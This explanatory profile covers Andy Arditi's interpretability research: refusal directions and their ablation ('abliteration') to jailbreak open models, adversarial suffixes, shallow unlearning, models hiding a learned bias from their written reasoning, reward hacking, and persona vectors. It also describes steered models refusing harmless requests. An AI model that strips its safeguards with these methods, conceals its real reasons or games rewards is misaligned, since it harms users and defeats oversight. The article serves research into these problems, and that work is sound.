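# Andy Arditi: from the MATS program to interpretability research on safety behaviors

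## Who is Andy Arditi, and how did he come to study AI safety?

Andy Arditi researches interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behavior by examining its internal workings. His best-known work is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a paper on how chat models decline harmful requests, published at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. He has since done research through the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which the AI company Anthropic funds and mentors outside safety researchers. He was still publishing on interpretability in 2026.

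Little is on record about Arditi's life before he worked on AI safety. His profile on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research first appears, has posts and comments but no biography, and no reliable public source gives his degree or any job he held before 2023. The only earlier technical work under his name is about auctions.

### The auction paper

In the fall of 2021 an Andy Arditi took Foundations of Blockchains, a Columbia University course. According to the course page, *COMS 6998-006*, students worked in teams of three or four and had to submit a report of 15 to 20 pages by December 17. His teammates were Pranav Garimidi, Dean Hirsch and Iason Milionis, and all four had Columbia email addresses. They listed their names alphabetically, so his being first doesn't indicate what he contributed. In September 2022 the four posted a later version of the report, *A Framework for Single-Item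 NFT Auction Mechanism Design* (2022), which appeared that year at a decentralized-finance workshop of the ACM's computer security conference. Roughgarden (2025) offered the course report to students as a sample in *COMS 4995-001*, the page for a later blockchain course at Columbia.

This Arditi is probably the interpretability researcher, though no statement of his own confirms it. The name matches, and a computer-science bibliography database lists at least nine papers from 2022 to 2025 under a single author entry, *Andy Arditi*, most of them about language models. Such databases can mistakenly combine people who share a name, so the match is only suggestive.

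The paper is about selling a non-fungible token (NFT), a one-of-a-kind blockchain asset that can certify ownership of something like a digital artwork. For single items, economists often favor the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding anything other than what the item is worth to them. On a blockchain, where bidders go by pseudonyms, a seller can undermine this by placing fake bids. If the top two bids are 100 and 60, an honest seller collects 60, but a seller who sees the bids and adds a fake one at 99 collects 99.

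In the course report, Arditi, Garimidi and colleagues, in *An Initial Framework for NFT Auction Mechanism Design*, defined an auction as three rules applied to the bids b₁, …, bₙ. An allocation rule picks the winner. A payment rule sets what each bidder pays, pᵢ, which is never more than the bid. A removal rule sets the part of that payment, rᵢ, that goes to nobody in the auction (the blockchain might destroy it), so the seller receives the sum of pᵢ − rᵢ. They then asked for three properties:

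- The seller cannot gain by submitting fake bids.
- Each bidder does best by bidding their true valuation.
- The seller and any group of bidders cannot gain, taken together, by agreeing on their bids in private.

They proved that no auction has all three. The obvious designs give some sense of why. In a second-price auction, the seller can profit by adding fake bids. If winners pay their own bids instead, the seller gains nothing from fake bids, but every bidder has a reason to bid low. Keeping the second-price rule but destroying the whole payment removes the seller's motive to fake bids and keeps bidders honest. But then the seller and the bidders can all profit by agreeing to bid low, since less of their money is destroyed.

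To get around the problem, the team stopped defending against collusion among bidders and dealt only with an untrustworthy seller. A smart contract (a program that runs on the blockchain) acts as auctioneer. Bidders submit cryptographically sealed bids and open them later, with a financial incentive to open every one, so a seller who wants to plant a fake bid must do it without seeing the other bids.

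### From auctions to the inside of a language model

None of this concerns AI, and his reasons for turning to it are undocumented. The first sign of the change is an undated LessWrong greeting in which Arditi wrote that he had "recently become very interested in AI interpretability". His first known project in the field concerned refusal, a chat model's trained tendency to decline requests it treats as harmful.

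A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an output from the list and adds it to the list, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Activations are all the numbers a network computes while processing an input, including the residual stream. Each layer also contains attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Llama-2-7b-chat, the open-weight Meta model that Arditi studied, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and its residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token.

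A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some property varies. If harmful requests tend to put the point further along a certain line than harmless requests do, then the position along that line carries information about harm, which later layers can use. Researchers can use it too, by measuring how far along the line an input falls. They can also add a vector that moves the point either way along the line and see what the model then writes, a technique called activation steering.

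By late 2023, developers could train models to refuse harmful requests, but nobody could describe the steps inside a model that lead from such a request to a refusal. Arditi studied this in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), a Berkeley program that pairs newcomers with mentors on short projects. He worked with his mentor, Nina Rimsky (now Nina Panickssery), and Oscar Obeso. They posted their results on December 8, 2023 as *Refusal mechanisms* and described them as initial experiments.

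### Refusing to explain a pie

Arditi and Obeso wrote 16 harmful instructions and 16 harmless ones, all on the pattern "Tell me how to make a …". The object was something like a bomb or a virus in the harmful instructions and something like a pie or a teddy bear in the harmless ones. Because only the object changed, any difference in the model's activations had to come from it.

They also needed a number for how inclined the model was to refuse. Before it writes a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. Their refusal score, taken at the last position of the prompt, was

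refusal score = logit("Sorry") − logit("Sure").

The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a score of zero means the model gives "Sorry" and "Sure" equal probability, and a score of 3 means "Sorry" is about twenty times as likely. The score cleanly separated the harmful instructions from the harmless ones, but it is still a proxy for refusal. Most of the refusals shown in the post begin with "I cannot fulfill your request", and none begin with "Sorry", so the generated text is an important check on the scores.

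Arditi and Obeso mainly used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which ones cause a behavior. They ran the model on a harmful prompt and stored its activations. Then they ran it on a harmless prompt, replaced one piece of the residual stream with the stored version, and measured the refusal score. They repeated this for each layer and token position to find which ones cause refusal.

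Two regions of the map were predictable. Patching the early layers at the object's position changes the object in the request from a pie to a bomb, and patching the late layers at the final position replaces an answer that the model has nearly finished computing. Patching layers 5 to 15 at position 17 also produced refusal, which was surprising because the token there was only a bracket, part of the marker that closes the user's turn.

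With the residual stream patched at that bracket in layer 9, the model declined to explain how to make "a pie or any other harmful or illegal item". Its response was still about pies and went on to mention food safety, so the patch had changed whether the model treated the task as harmful without changing which task it identified.

Next they looked for the components that write this signal. Most of it came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10, so they patched the heads there one at a time and kept the six whose patching score exceeded 0.005. Patching only these six at the bracket produced a partial refusal, in which the model wrote that it was happy to help but then warned that it could not give a recipe involving "drugs or underage labor". When Arditi and Obeso doubled the heads' contribution, the model refused outright. It also refused requests involving a fishing rod, a quilt and a teddy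 bear. Its replies objected that someone might fish without a license and that the quilt might be for a drug lord, and they classed the teddy bear with living beings.

The patch gave the model a signal of harm but no reason for refusing a quilt, so the model made up these excuses to fit. When a reader asked whether it would back down if challenged, Arditi took a conversation in which the model had already refused a request about pie, stopped intervening, and objected that pies are harmless. The model apologized and declined to help with a pie "high in calories, sugar, or unhealthy fats", though it offered tips for a healthier one.

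### One direction from six heads

The post already contained the idea that Arditi became known for the following year. For each of the six heads, he and Obeso subtracted its average output on harmless prompts from its average output on harmful ones. The resulting vector points in the direction that the head's output shifts when a request is harmful. The six vectors were similar, so Arditi and Obeso averaged them into one, which they called the "refusal direction".

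They tested it by steering. Adding the vector to the residual stream at the bracket, in layers 5 to 10, made the model refuse to explain a smoothie. Subtracting it in the same place made the model start to comply with a dangerous request that it would normally refuse. The post gives one example of each and no success rates, so it shows that the effect exists in this setting but not how reliable it is. Arditi later reported, in a 2024 discussion, that subtracting a refusal direction at particular layers had not consistently bypassed refusal while keeping the model's text coherent.

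Based on these results, he and Obeso proposed that refusal happens in three stages. Early layers identify the task. Somewhat later layers use this to compute whether the task is harmful. Later layers combine the two and produce a refusal if the harm signal is on. The experiments mostly concern the middle stage, and they support the claim that the model stores the task and its harmfulness separately. The post offers the rest as a rough hypothesis.

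Another reader asked whether turning the six heads off stops the model from refusing. Arditi and Obeso had tried this on harmful prompts in two ways. In one test they replaced the heads' outputs with those from a harmless prompt, and in the other they removed the heads' contribution entirely (ablation). The model still refused strongly both times. Arditi concluded that the heads were "sufficient to induce refusal, but not necessary", and that other pathways must trigger it too.

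This seems to conflict with the steering result, where subtracting a vector built from those same heads did suppress refusal. A likely explanation is that other components write along the same direction. Silencing six heads removes only their share of the signal, while subtracting the vector at six successive layers can also cancel what the other components contribute. If that is right, the direction is a better target for controlling refusal than any list of heads, and the natural next experiment is to remove the direction itself.

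It was also unclear how far the findings applied beyond this setup. Preliminary runs with other prompt templates gave similar results, and four refusal heads appeared in all of them. But every harmful prompt named a dangerous object, and models refuse for many other reasons. One commenter suspected that the six heads might track different kinds of harm. The similarity of their vectors is some evidence against this, but prompts covering only one kind of harm could hardly settle the question.

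Another of Arditi's early forum exchanges shows his confidence that such mechanisms can be understood. A study of how Llama-2 suppresses a forbidden word had suggested that even this simple behavior might be "computationally irreducible", because the researchers could build inputs that broke it. Arditi objected that they had found their attack by studying what the attention heads responded to, and that the attack then worked as the analysis predicted. He considered this a success for mechanistic explanation, because the researchers had identified the faulty rule of thumb the model relied on.

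### MATS

He continued working on the refusal problem in a larger program, MATS, which places aspiring alignment researchers in streams, groups around one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. The initials long stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, but *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the program's alumni survey, expands them as Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. It gives the size of a cohort as about 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

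In summer 2025, MATS offered newcomers a $12,000 stipend, a research phase from mid-June to late August, and at least an hour a week with their mentor, with more frequent contact over Slack (*Apply to MATS 8.0*, 2025). Fellows can apply to continue afterward, and MATS's *Summer 2026* reports that roughly 80% of those who applied in recent cohorts got an extension.

Arditi's mentor there was Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose stream had its own selection process. In the winter 2023–24 program, Nanda's candidates spent a month on a remote curriculum and finished with a research sprint. Their sprint work helped determine who stayed for the main phase.

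## What did he find about refusal at MATS, and has it held up?

Arditi brought the refusal project into Nanda's stream in the winter 2023–24 program, where Wes Gurnee of MIT co-supervised it. Obeso continued working on it with him, and Aaquib Syed of the University of Maryland joined them. They set out to find the "refusal circuit", the attention heads and neurons that turn a harmful request into a refusal. Their April 2024 post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, reports that several kinds of patching gave them a rough outline of a circuit but little insight into how refusal works.

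So they stopped searching for individual components and studied what those components add to the residual stream. They hypothesized that many different harmful requests produce the same intermediate signal there, and that the model refuses once the signal is present. If so, erasing the signal should prevent refusal, and adding it should cause refusal even when a request is harmless. In hindsight, they thought it made sense that the circuit search had stalled, because models learn to refuse during fine-tuning, which seems to nudge activations toward certain regions more than it builds new circuits.

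In a later review of the post, written when the paper had more than 400 citations, Nanda described the direction as Arditi's "fallback idea" for using partial results from the circuit search to jailbreak a model (make it comply with requests it would normally refuse). At first, Nanda "didn't think the paper was that big a deal" because he already assumed that most concepts correspond to single directions, but he wrote in the review that he had been wrong. It became the most cited paper he had supervised at MATS.

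### Taking a direction out

The full paper followed in June. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged its activations over each group. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions).

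They computed a vector at each of many places in the network, then used a separate set of instructions to choose the one that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behavior least.

To cause refusal, they added r to the activations. To suppress it, they used directional ablation, which removes from an activation x whatever lies along the direction:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂.

Here r̂ is r shrunk to length 1, and x · r̂ measures how far x extends along it.

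To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the residual stream had only two numbers per token, averaging (8, 9) on harmful instructions and (2, 1) on harmless ones. Then r = (6, 8), which has length 10, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request with activation (13, 9) has an extent along r̂ of 13 × 0.6 + 9 × 0.8 = 15. Ablation subtracts 15 × (0.6, 0.8) = (9, 12) and leaves (4, −3). The extent along r̂ is now 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0, and the component at right angles to r̂ is unchanged. Conversely, adding r to a harmless request at (3, 1) gives (9, 9), which raises its extent from 2.6 to 12.6, about the level of a typical harmful request.

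The example also shows why ablation can work where subtraction fails. Subtracting r from (13, 9) gives (7, 1), which still has a component of 5 along the direction. Subtracting r from a weaker case that starts at (7, 1) overshoots, leaving a component of −5. Ablation sets the component to zero in both cases. In the comments on the post, Arditi offered a rough explanation, though he wasn't sure it was right. Some features, such as sentiment, vary continuously, and steering works well on them in both directions. Refusal seems more like a switch, so it makes more sense to turn it off than to push it to negative values.

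### Thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families and had 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of the instructions. With the direction ablated, refusal nearly disappeared and the models produced unsafe answers. A reader of the April post estimated that 2 to 7% of refusals remained.

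They scored each answer twice, once by checking for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and once by using a separate model to judge whether the answer was harmful. The second score matters because a broken model could pass the first check. Arditi pointed out that a model that only wrote "turtle turtle turtle" would not be refusing, but it would not be giving harmful help either.

Adding the direction had the opposite effect, causing refusals in a test on 100 harmless instructions. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses "can put strain on the body". This resembles Llama-2's excuses about pies and quilts in the SPAR experiments.

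Results on a second benchmark, HarmBench, were less uniform. On its 159 harmful requests, the modified Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% when it had no system prompt (instructions that a developer puts before a conversation), but with only 22.6% when it had its default one. Qwen 7B complied with more than 70% either way. Llama-2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's does not, though further tests suggested that the wording alone didn't explain the gap. Some models can therefore still refuse many harmful requests after the direction is removed.

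The models' other abilities were mostly unaffected. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, down from 79.9% before the change, and 90.8% on grade-school math problems, down from 91.2%. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Scores on it fell consistently, by 2.3 points for Llama-3 70B and 3.5 for Yi 34B. The team noted that the test covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

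### How adversarial suffixes get past refusal

Arditi and colleagues also used the refusal direction to study an existing attack, the adversarial suffix. This is a string, usually meaningless to people, that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. They took one suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B and ran each of 128 harmful instructions alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. At the last token before the reply, they measured the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

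Similarity was high for the plain instructions and stayed high with the random string. With the adversarial suffix it fell to about the level of harmless instructions. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction normally attend to the harmful instruction, but when the suffix was added they attended to it instead, and their contribution dropped.

Arditi saw a possible defense in this. These models process text from left to right, so a suffix cannot change the activations on the words before it. The signal remains on the harmful words but does not reach the end of the prompt, so a monitor that checks every position could detect it. The analysis covers one suffix on the smallest of the 13 models, and the team did not claim that it explains such attacks in general.

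### Publishing a jailbreak

Anyone with an open model's weights can make the change permanent. The team published anyway, mainly because people could already undo safety training cheaply by fine-tuning a model on harmful examples. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their simpler method "marginally lowers the bar". It could jailbreak a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing. They hoped that evidence of how fragile the safeguards are would inform decisions about releasing more powerful models.

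Nanda had agreed at the time, because he thought anyone who really wanted a jailbroken model would fine-tune one. In his review, he concedes that he misjudged the demand. By then Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, had about 5,000 models with "abliterated" in their names, a term taken from a popular adaptation of the technique. Three of them had more than 100,000 downloads. He still thought that jailbroken open models would have existed without the paper, and that its effect on research outweighed its other effects.

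One commenter was disappointed that researchers who worry about existential risk would treat refusals as a safety matter at all, since in his view a model that does what its user asks is not misaligned. Nanda replied that this was "first and foremost" interpretability work. The team wanted to test their understanding of a model's internals by seeing whether it could accomplish anything on a real task. Nanda had little interest in whether chatbots use rude words, and he didn't think refusals had much to do with models that deceive their developers. But he did think refusals would matter for preventing misuse, for instance once models could help terrorists make better bioweapons.

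Another commenter doubted that the work passed Nanda's own test, because removing refusal this way wasn't realistically useful and so couldn't validate the methods. The 5,000 models are fairly strong evidence that it is useful, since people with a practical goal chose the technique when fine-tuning was available. But their goal was to remove a safeguard, so the models are not evidence that the same understanding helps anyone build a better one.

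### The dispute over credit

Within a day or so of the post, people began arguing about how much of it was new. Dan Hendrycks passed on a message from Andy Zou, his co-author and the first author on the 2023 paper *Representation Engineering*. Zou wrote that Section 6.2 of the paper "shows exactly this" and that a demo in its code repository jailbroke a model by adding a "harmlessness" direction.

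Arditi replied that he had read Section 6.2 closely before writing and that it showed something else. As he summarized it, Zou and his co-authors had found directions that distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with 90% accuracy in one model, Vicuna-13B. The accuracy held even when a jailbreak stopped the model from refusing, so the directions tracked harmfulness rather than refusal. Their intervention made the model refuse more often. Arditi agreed that causing refusal by adding a vector was not new. He saw his team's contribution as a way to bypass refusal consistently while keeping the model coherent. He hadn't known about the demo, which covered one prompt on one model.

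Arditi conceded that the post lacked a related-work section, apologized for overlooking it, and took responsibility. The team added one on April 28. It credits *Representation Engineering* and several other papers, including earlier work by Nora Belrose and colleagues that erased concepts such as grammatical categories at every layer of a model. The team also removed a section on how to cite the post, to make clear that it was an informal write-up. Arditi continued to reject the "serious allegation" that the work was the same. On April 30 he added that the sentence "This should be cited" had appeared in Hendrycks's comment only after he had answered it, which was why his reply dealt with duplication and not citation.

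Panickssery, who had proposed extracting a refusal direction in 2023 and later became a co-author, considered the work new compared with both her own and Zou's. She had tried to remove refusal herself and found it hard to do completely without exactly the right technique. She was not neutral, but her account fits the record. The complaint about citations was fair, but the paper did not duplicate earlier work. Others had introduced the general idea of steering with directions, and Nanda writes in his review that he often meets people who wrongly credit this paper with it.

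### One direction or several?

The most direct challenge to the title's strong claim came a year later, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025). They trained a direction rather than computing one from averages. They adjusted a vector step by step until ablating it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it left answers to harmless requests unchanged. Their directions did about 40% less damage to TruthfulQA scores on average, which suggests that some of the damage Arditi saw came from an imprecise direction.

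They then searched for cones of directions. A cone contains every mixture of a few basic directions, with no negative amounts. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions control refusal. As they added dimensions, more of the directions they sampled worked poorly, especially in smaller models.

Several directions could still all act through one mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues observed that removing one direction early in the network can weaken another in later layers, even when the two are at right angles. So they looked for directions that don't affect each other anywhere in the network, and found several that still suppressed refusal much better than random vectors did. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of these together worked better than ablating the original kind of direction. One weakness is that they trained every direction toward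 the same target answers, which they had generated with the original method.

None of this overturns the 2024 experiments. One direction is enough to turn refusal off in these models, but other directions can do it too, and refusal probably involves more than one mechanism. The phrase "a single direction" is therefore misleading as a full description of how the models refuse.

The 2024 paper also studied only refusals of harmful requests, but models refuse for other reasons too. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed directions for 11 categories of request, including requests that are incomplete or that ask for something the model can't do. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of the 11 had nearly the same effect, making three models refuse both harmful and harmless prompts. The refusals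 differed in style, with some giving a legal disclaimer, for example, and others a confused request for more information.

Removing a direction had less uniform effects. When they ablated the safety direction, the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the non-safety requests. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories worked much more broadly, reversing 69.5% to 87.1% of refusals, depending on the model. This suggests that refusal has a large shared component along with more specialized ones.

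In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found that one dimension was enough to control refusals that came from safety training in two small models, and that extra dimensions added almost nothing. When models refused harmless questions because an instruction told them to refuse everything, even five dimensions did not give reliable control. Arditi's result held up for the behavior he had studied, but it does not extend to everything that looks like a refusal.

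### Other languages

Arditi's team had worked in English. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues translated the harmful and harmless prompts into 13 more languages and found that the refusal direction from English removed refusal in nearly all of them. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, typically raising compliance with harmful requests to around 90% or more. Yoruba was the outlier, with the three models they examined most closely complying with 57 to 83% of harmful requests before any intervention.

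Yoruba was also the only language in the set with very few resources for training models, so Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the work in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on one Qwen model. The English direction raised compliance with harmful requests in Belarusian from 24% to 99%. Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik had little effect, raising compliance in English from about 5% to only 6% and 33%.

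The likely reason is that the model hardly distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in Bashkir and Tajik, where it already complied with about 90% of harmful ones. The difference between the two averages would then contain little information about refusal. The direction seems to be shared across the languages in which safety training was effective, but it can't be recovered from those in which it wasn't.

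### Newer models

In 2024 the team avoided saying what the direction represents, which might be refusal, harm or danger, or nothing with a simple name. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied this in OLMo-3, a model whose developers also released versions from earlier in its training. Ablating the direction cut refusals from 25% to zero and barely affected the model's moral judgments. Before safety training, the model already represented moral content but had only a weak forerunner of the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.155. In a causal test, refusal depended mainly on a narrow signal of harm and not on the wider moral content. Safety training therefore appears to have added a new and fairly shallow refusal mechanism to what the model had already learned, which would explain why refusal is so easy to remove.

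The basic effect also appears in more recent models. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, derived a direction from the effect of single alarming words and used it to raise and lower refusal in eight models, most newer than any in the 2024 paper. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared older and newer releases of open models and found that refusal had not become uniformly harder to remove.

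Reblitz-Richardson also studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, and found that its refusals depend on the signal of harm too. But its written reasoning could lead it to either refuse or comply, so in models like this the decision may not be settled by the time the model finishes reading the request, which is where Arditi looked for it.

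## What did he study next, and with whom?

In summer 2024 Arditi worked in another MATS stream, led by Ethan Perez of Anthropic. He and Bilal Chughtai spent a few days there on unlearning, which tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a model instead of training the model to withhold it. They examined RMU, a method that fine-tunes a model so that hazardous prompts push its activations toward one large random vector, while its activations on other text stay the same. For example, the altered model answers a question about flu mutations with gibberish.

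Arditi computed the direction of this "junk" by comparing average activations in the original and altered models, then ablated it as he had done with refusal. As he reported in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024), the model became coherent again. On a test of hazardous knowledge, it regained about 71% of the lost performance in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. Much of the method's effect therefore came from hiding the knowledge, though some of the effect survived the ablation. Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests make unlearning look weaker than it is by adding new information to the model. This objection applies less here, because ablation doesn't train the model.

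One of RMU's creators asked in the comments whether the method was really unlearning or a robust kind of refusal. Arditi answered that he thought of refusal as an "implicit classifier, sitting in front of the model". A jailbreak that gets past the classifier reaches a capability that is still intact. Unlearning is meant to remove the capability, so getting past the classifier should not help an attacker. His results put RMU somewhere between the two. Mantas Mazeika, another of RMU's creators, replied that he was glad to see more work on the method's weakness to attackers with access to a model's internals, which the RMU paper had already acknowledged and demonstrated in experiments.

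### What comes before a refusal

The refusal paper had not explained what causes a model to produce the refusal signal. Daniel Lee and Eric Breck studied this question in a two-week sprint, part of the training phase of Nanda and Arthur Conmy's next MATS stream. Arditi was their teaching assistant, and he and Lee extended the experiments afterward for *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of features, many of which match a recognizable concept. For each prompt, they calculated which features in layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B would most raise the refusal signal in layer 15. For a question about testing a new bacterium in the lab, the calculation identified an "infectious disease" feature. When they strengthened it, the model refused and warned of a "potentially dangerous pathogen".

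A commenter pointed out that models often invent their reasons after refusing, as Llama-2 had done with the teddy bear. Arditi agreed, but noted that in this case the model's reasons matched the features. The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from three prompts that the model was already close to refusing, which Arditi called "very cherry-picked". He did not expect the method to find much interpretable in prompts further from the border between refusing and complying.

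### Reasons a model leaves out

Developers hope to catch misbehavior by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which works only if the reasoning shows what drives the answer. In early 2025 Arditi tested this with Marvin Li, Joe Benton and Miles Turpin in a preliminary study, *Do models say what they learn?* They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 2.5 7B as a loan officer, rewarding it for approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. After training, it followed this rule about 99.5% of the time but never gave nationality as a reason. It excused a $1,090 deficit for a Canadian but treated the same deficit as a serious risk for an otherwise identical American. Its earlier training as a chat assistant may have made it less likely to mention such a bias.

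When Arditi switched the nationality in the prompt but kept the written reasoning, 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, which suggested that the decision mostly depended on the reasoning. The pseudonymous writer gwern objected that the model had probably decided first and was only using its excuses as a convenient record of the decision, so more training would weaken the dependence. Arditi agreed with this description and tried one of gwern's suggested tests. When the model could add to its reasoning, 75% of recommendations stayed the same, and when he deleted the second half and let the model continue from there, 37% did. Gwern still considered the dependence "fragile and temporary" and warned against assuming it in larger models. The main finding holds in either case, because the reasoning left out the rule. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* describes a similar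 gap in models that learned to solve a grid-world game but could not state its rules.

Arditi had noticed that training can hardly reinforce an honest explanation if the model never writes one. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tried supplying such explanations first. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning edited to admit when a hint in the question influenced the answer. Then they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for following hints to wrong answers. Afterward, 6% of its responses followed a hint without admitting it, compared with 88% when they skipped the fine-tuning. Both versions followed the hints at least 99% of the time, so the method makes this kind of cheating visible but does not reduce it.

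### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic launched the Fellows Program as a pilot in which 10 to 15 people would work full time for six months. The company planned to start the first cohort in March 2025, and Arditi was probably in it, since he was doing research in the program by May. Fellows now work for four months, and Anthropic counts more than 200 participants since early 2025. Over 35% of fellows in past cohorts later joined the company full time.

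Arditi worked closely with Runjin Chen, and his mentor was Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. In May 2025 Arditi and Chen studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly in general. They produced it in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B by training them on bad medical advice, then used sparse autoencoders with 131,072 features to see what had changed. The features that had grown stronger included ones for an evil persona, psychological manipulation and sarcasm. Removing ten features from a single layer made misaligned answers much less common but didn't eliminate them. Chen and Arditi dropped the project when they learned of similar work at OpenAI, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which had found such features in GPT-4o. They later released their autoencoders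 and early results as *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025).

### Persona vectors

Their next project was also about character traits but used a simpler tool. They chose a trait and computed a direction for it, which they called a persona vector, instead of searching through thousands of features for ones that looked like traits. Chen is the first author and Arditi the second, followed by Henry Sleight, Owain Evans and Lindsey. In its announcement of August 1, 2025, *Persona vectors*, Anthropic credits participants in the Fellows Program with leading the research. Sleight had earlier provided research management for the loan study, and Evans leads Truthful AI, one of two outside safety labs that DeepLearning.AI lists among the team's affiliations in *Toward Steering LLM Personality*.

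A chatbot's character can change in ways its developers don't intend. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for users and threatened blackmail. Smaller changes, such as a gradual increase in flattery, are harder to notice. Chen, Arditi and their coauthors wanted a way to measure these changes inside the model and to control them.

Their method takes only a trait's name and a plain-language description. An automated process uses these to write prompts that lead the model to show the trait and others that lead it to do the opposite. It then averages the model's activations over each set of responses and subtracts the second average from the first. Arditi had computed the refusal direction the same way, but from two kinds of request instead of two kinds of response.

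The team worked with Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and concentrated on three traits: evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up information). They also tried politeness, apathy, humor and optimism. To test the vectors, they added them to the model's activations while it was writing. The evil vector made it write about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made it invent facts. These results show that the vectors affect the traits but, as with refusal, they don't show that only one direction controls each trait.

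The team also tested whether a vector could predict how strongly a reply would show a trait. They wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging the trait to encouraging it, and measured how far the activations extended along the vector before the model began to reply. Higher values predicted replies that showed more of the trait. Developers could use this measurement to notice when a model's character changes during a conversation, and a high value for sycophancy could warn users that they might not be getting a straight answer. But the team had designed these prompts to vary the trait, and a gradual change over a long conversation would probably be harder to detect.

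### Adding a trait to prevent it

The more original experiments concern changes during training. The team built datasets that give a model bad traits when it trains on them. One contained only math problems with wrong answers, yet a model trained on it became more evil and sycophantic and made up more information. Across the datasets, the change in a trait correlated strongly with how far the model's activations moved along that trait's persona vector.

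One remedy is to subtract the vector after training, whenever the model generates text. This reversed the changes but made the model less capable, as measured by MMLU, a test of broad knowledge that Arditi had also used in the refusal paper.

The team's alternative, preventative steering, adds the bad trait's vector during training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's activations start at 0 along the evil vector, and that the answers in the training data are typical of a model at 4. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they add those 4 units. If the researchers add the 4 units themselves during training, the weights change little in that direction, so the model is still near 0 when they stop adding the vector afterward.

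Anthropic loosely compares preventative steering to a vaccine. The analogy is imperfect because a vaccine works by training the body to respond, while the added vector spares the model from learning something. In the experiments, preventative steering kept the traits low with little or no loss on MMLU. The team notes in its LessWrong summary, *Persona vectors*, that the method builds on earlier proposals to intervene on activations during fine-tuning. The method is limited because developers must know which trait to guard against before they train.

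### Screening the training data

The vectors can also help predict which data will cause trouble. For each prompt in a dataset, the team compared the response in the data with the one the model would have written itself:

projection difference = average of (a_data − a_own) · v̂.

Here a_data and a_own are the model's activations on the two responses, and v̂ is the persona vector scaled to length 1. If a dataset's answers average 5 units along the sycophancy vector and the model's own average 2, the difference is 3, and training on the data should make the model more sycophantic. The comparison matters because training a model on data that resemble what it already writes changes it little.

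This measure predicted well which of the team's datasets would produce which traits. They also tested it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots, by fine-tuning models on the samples with the highest projection difference, on those with the lowest, and on a random selection. The high samples strengthened the trait compared with the random ones, and the low samples usually weakened it. The pattern held even after a language model filtered out the samples that openly showed the trait.

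Some of the samples it flagged looked harmless to human readers. Requests for romantic or sexual roleplay scored high for sycophancy, and responses to vague questions promoted hallucination. This may be the most useful result in practice, because a filter based only on the text would miss them.

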